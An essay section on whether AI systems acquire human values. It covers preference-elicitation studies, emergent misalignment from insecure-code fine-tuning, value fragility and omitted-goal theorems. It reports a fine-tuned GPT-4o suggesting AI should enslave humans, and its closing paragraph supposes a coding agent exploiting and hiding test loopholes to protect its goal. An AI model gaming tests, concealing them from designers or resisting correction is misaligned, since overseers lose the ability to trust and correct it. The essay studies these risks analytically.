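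### What language models appear to want

Language models give researchers something to measure, though it isn't obvious that the measurements are of values. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, using a set of about 500 outcomes. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the chance of its choosing $x$ over $y$ is

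$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. The more capable the model, the better one set of utilities fitted its answers. The largest models' preferences hardly ever went round in a circle.

No designer is likely to have chosen some of these preferences. The answers of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If these answers reflect real preferences, they are a good example of builders failing to produce the values they intended, and of a model becoming more consistent without becoming more humane.

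The exchange rates are fragile, however. The researchers didn't ask for them directly, but fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose, for illustration, that $N$ lives in country $k$ have the utility $a \ln N + b_k$. One life in country 2 is then worth

$$e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

lives in country 1. If the gap $b_2 - b_1$ is 0.23 and $a$ is 0.1, the rate is about ten to one. With the same gap and an $a$ of 1, it is only about 1.3 to one. A model that responds weakly to numbers can therefore seem to have an enormous national bias when it has only a slight leaning.

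Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested how stable such measurements are, also in 2025. They mainly asked whether models share the values of particular cultures. They found that trivial changes to a question's format could greatly alter the answers, that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and that instructions to answer as a member of some culture had erratic effects. They also returned to the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o say that it had no preference, which it usually did. A forced choice turns the slightest leaning into a preference, so the ten-to-one figure probably reflects how the question was asked more than what the model would do with ten Americans and one Japanese person in danger.

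Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked at ordinary use instead. From 700,000 anonymised conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept about 308,000 in which Claude's answer involved some judgement, and had a Claude model identify the values expressed. It found 3,307. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23 per cent of the conversations, and transparency, in about 17 per cent. The values varied with the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up particularly often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28 per cent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

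These are mostly the values of somebody doing a job. A human adviser might express similar values at work and care far more about friends and films at home, but Claude has no life outside work where researchers could look for other values. Using a Claude model to identify the values may also have biased the list towards those such models readily recognise. Still, the study is better evidence of how a model behaves with its users than a questionnaire would be.

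The most informative result for the orthogonality thesis came from Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including suggestions that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the apparent motive must have made the difference. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate of harmful or hostile answers reached about 50 per cent in some cases.

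Six thousand examples are a tiny fraction of a language model's training data, and they probably changed very little of what the model knew about the world. So Betley and colleagues produced two systems with similar abilities and very different attitudes, much as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. Goertzel cites the influence of training on language models as a sign that people can teach values to machines. That is reasonable, but it doesn't support his claim that intelligence brings good values with it, because if a small amount of training can make a capable model better or worse, its capability wasn't what kept it good.

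Another part of the result fits his view better. The researchers trained the model in one bad habit and it developed many others, which suggests that these models' values are linked. Researchers at OpenAI reported later in 2025 that such training strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model associated with villainous characters in text, and that a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. Someone who wanted a language model with exactly one absurd goal might find that other traits came with it. But this is a link between one value and another, and it can make a machine worse as easily as better.

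### Whether these models test the generation claim

None of these studies shows that modules useful for any goal can produce human values by themselves. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and people often write about jokes, pets, friends and films. If the model then appears to value friendship, it may have learned this from people who already did. This is a little like Bostrom's copied brain, but the source is the writing of millions of people, including liars and murderers. The bundles in the experiment on insecure code probably also come from human writing, since characters who secretly sabotage other people's work are seldom kind in other ways.

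Learning to predict text doesn't even determine which of these people the model will resemble. Before it is trained to be an assistant, a language model can continue a love letter or a ransom note equally well. It needs to represent both writers' values to predict what they will write, but it doesn't have to act on either set of values. Its developers then train it with further examples and rewards of their choosing, which make some kinds of answer more likely.

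A proper test would use a general learner that had never met human writing or human judgements. The nearest existing case may be AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It was rewarded only for the result, and it became extremely good at winning. Nothing in its play suggested that it had acquired any other goal, but its abilities were far too narrow to settle the question. A stronger test would put many general learners in a rich simulated world long enough to learn physics, language and one another's habits, and then see what they did when no reward depended on their actions. The researchers would still have to choose the reward that started the learning, so anything like friendship that appeared might have come from that choice.

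## What the argument shows about losing part of human value

A machine devoted to Mickey Mouse has none of the usual human values. Builders who try to make a kind machine but fail might produce one with values closer to human ones. It might try to give everyone company, jokes and films, but lack one other thing that people care about. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that this could be almost as bad as having none of them. He thought a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it matched human ones in detail.

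### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky relied on years of earlier blog posts and didn't set the argument out formally, but it has roughly four steps.

1. Human value has many parts, and for several of them, losing that part alone would leave the future nearly worthless.
2. Good things don't appear by themselves. They exist because some agent wants them and acts to get them.
3. A capable mind that lacks one of these values won't acquire it just by thinking harder.
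4. If such a mind controls the future, nobody with the power to restore the missing value will want to.

Yudkowsky supports the first step with three imaginary minds. The first has nearly all human values but doesn't mind repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible. He claims only that more than one of the possible losses would be this serious, not that all of them would be.

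The third step applies the orthogonality thesis to a nearly human mind. The mind that replays one experience won't see this as a mistake, because it isn't one by that mind's own standard. Yudkowsky writes that once such a value is gone, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". The fourth step is about power, and it can fail even if the other three are right.

Yudkowsky says he would welcome a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand. Someone could object that such a future would be fine, and that "worth" here therefore means only worth to humans. But he thinks anyone who likes this picture has already assumed that the beings are conscious, enjoy their lives, and do more than one thing. Those are human preferences too, and a machine that made paperclips wouldn't share them.

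### Boredom and efficient search

One objection to the boredom example is that every intelligent agent might dislike repetition, because any such agent has to look for better ways of doing things. Yudkowsky had answered this objection earlier the same month in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would be worst.

People dislike only some kinds of repetition. They don't get bored with breathing, or with changing their minds when they see new evidence, but they do get bored with playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* over and over, even if the colours on the screen change slightly. Yudkowsky suggests that people seek novelty in the things between these extremes, where there is still something to learn. They seek it for its own sake, although this desire probably evolved because it led our ancestors to explore.

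A machine that explores only as a means would behave differently. Suppose it has 1,000 days to make paperclips and starts at 100 a day. It can give up a day's production to look for a better method. The first day of searching raises its output by 10 a day, the second by 5, and each later day by half as much as the one before. The seventh day of searching loses about 120 paperclips and gains about 155 over the remaining 993 days. An eighth would lose about 120 and gain only 78. So the machine should search for seven days and then use the same method for 993. With 2,000 days, it should search for eight.

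Useful discoveries may not run out that quickly. A machine spreading through a galaxy would keep meeting unfamiliar planets, and might have good reason to study them for a very long time. But it would study them to learn how to turn them into paperclips. It wouldn't create new things, such as a second symphony, out of boredom with the old ones.

The essay's first commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people seem happy to succeed in the same way year after year and to want novelty mainly as a sign of status, such as a new car. Another reader contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who always need the next *Final Fantasy*. A third replied that even those who seem content with routine probably have more new experiences each year than it appears, and would find a life as repetitive as a video game unbearable.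 That sounds right, but it supports only the claim that most people want some variety, which is weaker than Yudkowsky's. People differ a lot in how much of that variety has to teach them anything.

### Working out a missing value from the others

In 2012 the defender claimed that human values are all parts of one value. If that were true, and people endorsed that one value, designers could repair an incomplete list of human values. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could have made a similar repair. Deep Blue judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts. If the engineers had lost the part that dealt with the safety of the king, they could have worked out a replacement, because they wanted to win games and every part was there to help do that.

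A designer who leaves out a human value can't reliably recover it by asking what would lead to the most descendants, because people don't want reproduction maximised. Suppose the missing value is the dislike of boredom. In our ancestors' surroundings, the answer might have been a moderate taste for new foods and places. For people whose machines provide everything, it might be no taste for novelty, since someone content to repeat the same day has more time for raising children. The same method would also treat the use of contraception as a fault to correct, though few people consider it one.

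Evolutionary history can still be evidence of what people value. A designer who knows that exploration helped our ancestors might suspect that people enjoy it, and check whether the list mentions it. But the designer would have to confirm that people enjoy it by asking or watching them, and would go by what they wanted if it differed from what had helped their ancestors.

A reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue suggested another way to recover a missing value. The reader doubted that human values would be consistent without the dislike of boredom, because it might be possible to derive that dislike from the remaining values. The reader also thought that people's ordinary statements about morality overlap a great deal, so a list of them with many inaccuracies and a few omissions could still lead to an acceptable result.

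Someone replied that this works only if the statements contain more information than the thing they describe. If you record a falling ball's position at fifty moments and lose one measurement, you can calculate it from the others, because a simple law connects them all. The respondent argued that if human morality is complicated, an AI will end up slightly wrong about everything on the list and completely wrong about whatever the list leaves out. The first reader did think morality was complicated, perhaps too complicated to model without imitating whole human minds, which makes it harder to see why the remaining values should be enough.

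Boredom seems a fairly good case for the first reader, because it affects so much else. People laugh less at a joke the tenth time, prefer friends who have something new to say, and want films to surprise them. Someone who knew this but had never heard of boredom could probably guess that people dislike repetition. They would find it much harder to infer a love of music from the same facts.

It also matters who does the inferring. A designer who wants a complete list has a reason to look for gaps, but a machine that only pursues the list does not, even if it can see what its designers forgot. If the list includes making discoveries but doesn't require them to be new, a machine can satisfy that entry by replaying the same discovery and counting each replay separately, as Yudkowsky feared.

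### How values combine

Whether losing one good thing ruins the rest depends on how the goods add up to a worthwhile life. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, with $x$ units going to one and $y$ to the other. Here are two ways to measure the total worth:

$$W_1 = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad W_2 = \sqrt{xy}$$

Under both measures, each extra unit of a good counts for less than the one before, and an even split is best. The measures differ in what happens when a good disappears.

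| Units for each good | Sum of square roots | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 14.1 | 49.0 |
| 99 and 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 and 0 | 10 | 0 |

If worth is the sum of the goods, value is fairly robust. Dropping one of two goods entirely still leaves about 71 per cent of the best result, and dropping one of ten would leave about 95 per cent. Value is fragile if worth depends on the product, because dropping any one good then leaves nothing.

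Human values probably combine partly as a sum and partly as a product. A world without films or kittens would be somewhat worse, but people led good lives before films existed. Consciousness is more like a factor in a product, since it is hard to see what a joke would be worth if nobody could find it funny. Boredom is harder to classify. Yudkowsky thinks endless repetition would make even the best experience nearly worthless, while some people would regard an eternity of identical happy moments as very good, though a bit monotonous.

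In the second row of the table, a machine cares about both goods but gets the balance slightly wrong, and it loses almost nothing under either measure. Having a value at slightly the wrong strength is a very different mistake from not having it at all. Yudkowsky's three minds are all missing a value entirely.

### The theorem on omitted goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about the second kind of mistake. In their model, a person cares about $L$ features of the world and gives a machine a score that includes only some of them. The person's utility $U$ rises with every feature. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources, so the possible states of the world $s$ are those that satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$. Each feature also has a minimum value. The machine never receives a new score, and it raises the one it has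 as far as possible.

The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the score leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the score includes.

This needn't be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem identifies when the damage has no limit. For every level of utility $u$, the set

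$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, this rules out letting one feature fall forever while making up for it with more of the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this condition holds, then for any incomplete score and any level of utility, however bad, the machine will eventually push the person down to that level or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete score that a machine can maximise while the person's utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

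The product in the table is an example if one measures each good by its logarithm, so that $U = \ln x + \ln y$. A machine that maximizes only the first good can raise the first term from $\ln 50$ to at most $\ln 100$, a gain of about 0.7. Each time it cuts the second good to a tenth, the person loses about 2.3, and it can do this any number of times. With the sum of square roots, the loss is limited, because the total is still 10 when the second good falls to zero.

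Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. They score the system on only the first two, because the others are hard to measure. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, their sum is 20. If none can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of the first two will raise each of them to about 7.1 and cut the others to zero. The total falls to 14.1, so the designers are worse off than when they started but haven't lost everything.

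Real goods do have minimum levels, but some of those levels are terrible. The theorem is most worrying for features such as health or freedom, where a person could end up far below anything they would accept. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can do better when the assumptions are relaxed so that the score can refer to the whole state of the world or be updated as things change. They take this as support for two existing proposals, penalising a machine for large side effects and having it keep learning from people what they want.

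### Nearly right values

In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned the fragility argument. She pointed out that the usual examples involve someone who writes a description of a good future and forgets a whole item, such as consciousness. This is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine that has learned from many pictures can produce a convincing face, though nobody has written a complete description of one. If a machine learned what a flourishing life looks like in the same way, Grace expected its mistakes to be much less serious than those of someone who spent an hour writing a description. She also thought that a hundred people who spent a hundred years on a written description might get quite close.

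A commenter answered that a machine trying to maximise something will look for errors in its own picture of human morality and exploit them. There is good evidence that learned concepts have such errors. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a network trained to recognise objects would score as highly as possible. They found patterns that looked like static to people but that the network labelled, with more than 99 per cent confidence, as objects such as an armadillo. So a system can be very reliable on ordinary pictures and still be badly wrong about the picture it scores highest.

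Grace's other objection is that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the machine's values become permanent and the machine then controls nearly everything. If AI instead becomes a growing part of the world while people can still modify or replace it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems make 1 per cent of important decisions and their share doubles every year, reaching 64 per cent after six years. Suppose too that half of their decisions are bad at first. If people halve that error rate every year, it will be below 1 per cent after six years. If they cut it by only a tenth each year, it will still be about 27 per cent.

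She notes that the world is already full of things that don't share broad human values, including corporations and some individuals, and that laws and social pressure keep redirecting them. It's not obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse, and she thinks a future it controlled might still look like a wonderful utopia, if not the best one imaginable. The comparison with corporations is helpful as long as AI systems remain about as easy to restrain. A company usually can't outwit every court and regulator at once, but a superintelligence might.

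### Other people's values

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why we should trust other humans with the future if small differences in values are enough to ruin it. The best general reason he found to expect such fragility is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Two agents with slightly different values may agree about every ordinary choice. Enormous power would give them far more options, most of them unlike anything in ordinary life, and they may not agree at all about which is best.

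That reasoning applies to people as well as machines. A utilitarian who cares about total happiness and one who cares only about preventing suffering can agree that it is good to feed the hungry and wrong to steal from the poor. But given unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept repeated perfect moments, or pleasant experiences without contact with reality. If Yudkowsky is right about those values, these friends are close to paperclip maximisers by his standards. Even two people who want as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which mental state that is.

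The reply that people would come to agree after enough reflection is, according to Carlsmith, a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. He also says the human mind is much like Soares's picture of an early AI, a tangle of impulses that could settle in many different ways. If this makes the AI's final values unpredictable, it should make a person's unpredictable too.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce a much better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and he doesn't conclude that everybody should try to become dictator. He uses the comparison to suggest that either fragility is weaker than it sounds or the real danger is any single agent with complete control. People with different values have mostly lived together without having to find out what each would do with unlimited power, partly because laws and rivals restrain them.

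In the table, two people who both value two goods, but weight them 50:50 and 60:40, would each be almost completely satisfied by the other's ideal world. Someone who doesn't value the second good at all would produce a world that the first two might consider worthless. So human differences are dangerous in this way mainly where some people lack a value that others regard as essential. Carlsmith's friends who don't care about contact with reality may be an example, but most disagreements about how to balance family, work and pleasure are not.

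A balance of power isn't enough by itself either. Carlsmith notes that a world shared by machines that each want a different kind of office supplies might be no better for people than a world with only one such machine. People would also need enough power to protect what they care about. One of his readers objected that the same argument would count against ordinary population growth, which also fills the world with beings whose values differ from one's own, yet nobody seems worse off for sharing the Earth with 8 billion people instead of 800 million. The reader accepted that the comparison could fail if AI systems were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. That is a large exception, since newborn humans have little power and grow up among the people they will later have to live with.

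### Knowing human values and having them

When Yudkowsky wrote about boredom in 2009, no computer could discuss it sensibly, but language models now can. They can usually explain why repeating the same happy minute forever would be a disappointing future, and can raise problems a designer hadn't thought of.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, later a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that people should be less worried because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people could. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had written as if that distinction would be very hard to specify. They replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and had doubted only that it would care about them. But Barnett was making a slightly different point, that designers no longer had to write a description of human values from scratch because they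 could use a model's judgements as the standard.

Barnett's observation weakens the part of the case that depends on forgotten items, but it doesn't show that a machine will pursue what it can describe. In the notation used earlier, a model's knowledge of what people like is part of its predictions, $f$, while what it pursues depends on its score, $u$. The version of GPT-4o that turned hostile after training on insecure code could presumably still describe what people consider kind.

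Designers can try to move the knowledge from $f$ to $u$ by rewarding a machine according to a model's estimate of how good people would find each outcome. Suppose the estimate is accurate for all but one of a million possible plans, a bad one that it rates above all the others. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never pick that one, but a machine that compares all million and chooses the highest score always will.

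*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns this concern into a mathematical model. It compares two machines that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, like a humanoid robot with an untrained controller, which falls over and lies there. This machine is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen score, so it competently rearranges the world into something people would probably hate. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

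They then ask how much a designer would have to tell the machine to keep it above the threshold. Let $r^*$ be what the designer really wants and $\hat r$ the score the machine receives. If the designer sends a message of $k$ bits, and the machine bases its score on that message, then

$$k \ge I(r^*; \hat r)$$

where $I$ measures how much the score reveals about the designer's real wishes. Twenty answers of yes or no, for example, can pick out at most one set of wishes from about a million. Marklund and colleagues argue that under their conditions, a safe score for a sufficiently capable machine would take an impractically large number of bits. They apply this to scores that a machine learns from people's choices or from a written constitution, as well as to scores that someone writes by hand. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns its reward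 for preventing outages and passing simulated tests.

Their result partly supports both sides. It suggests that a learned picture of human values can be good but not good enough for a machine with unlimited abilities, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. But they also prove that limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount leads to valuable results, which fits Grace's expectation that imperfect values can be useful when no machine has complete control.

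How far the result applies to real systems depends on its assumptions. The score concerns only outcomes, but a language model also learns by imitating what people write, which Marklund and colleagues count as a different kind of objective. The amount of information needed would also be impractical to collect by asking people questions. It may be less impractical to get from the trillions of words a language model has read, though much of that text is repetitive or unrelated to values.

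The most important assumption is probably that the score is fixed and contains no information about the machine's surroundings beyond what the designer's wishes reveal. A designer who sees the coding agent find a loophole in the tests and then closes it breaks that assumption, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. The designer can keep doing this only while the agent allows it. An agent whose goal is already a high score on the old tests has the reason Bostrom described to protect that goal. If it is capable enough, it may hide the loophole instead of using it where the designer can see.
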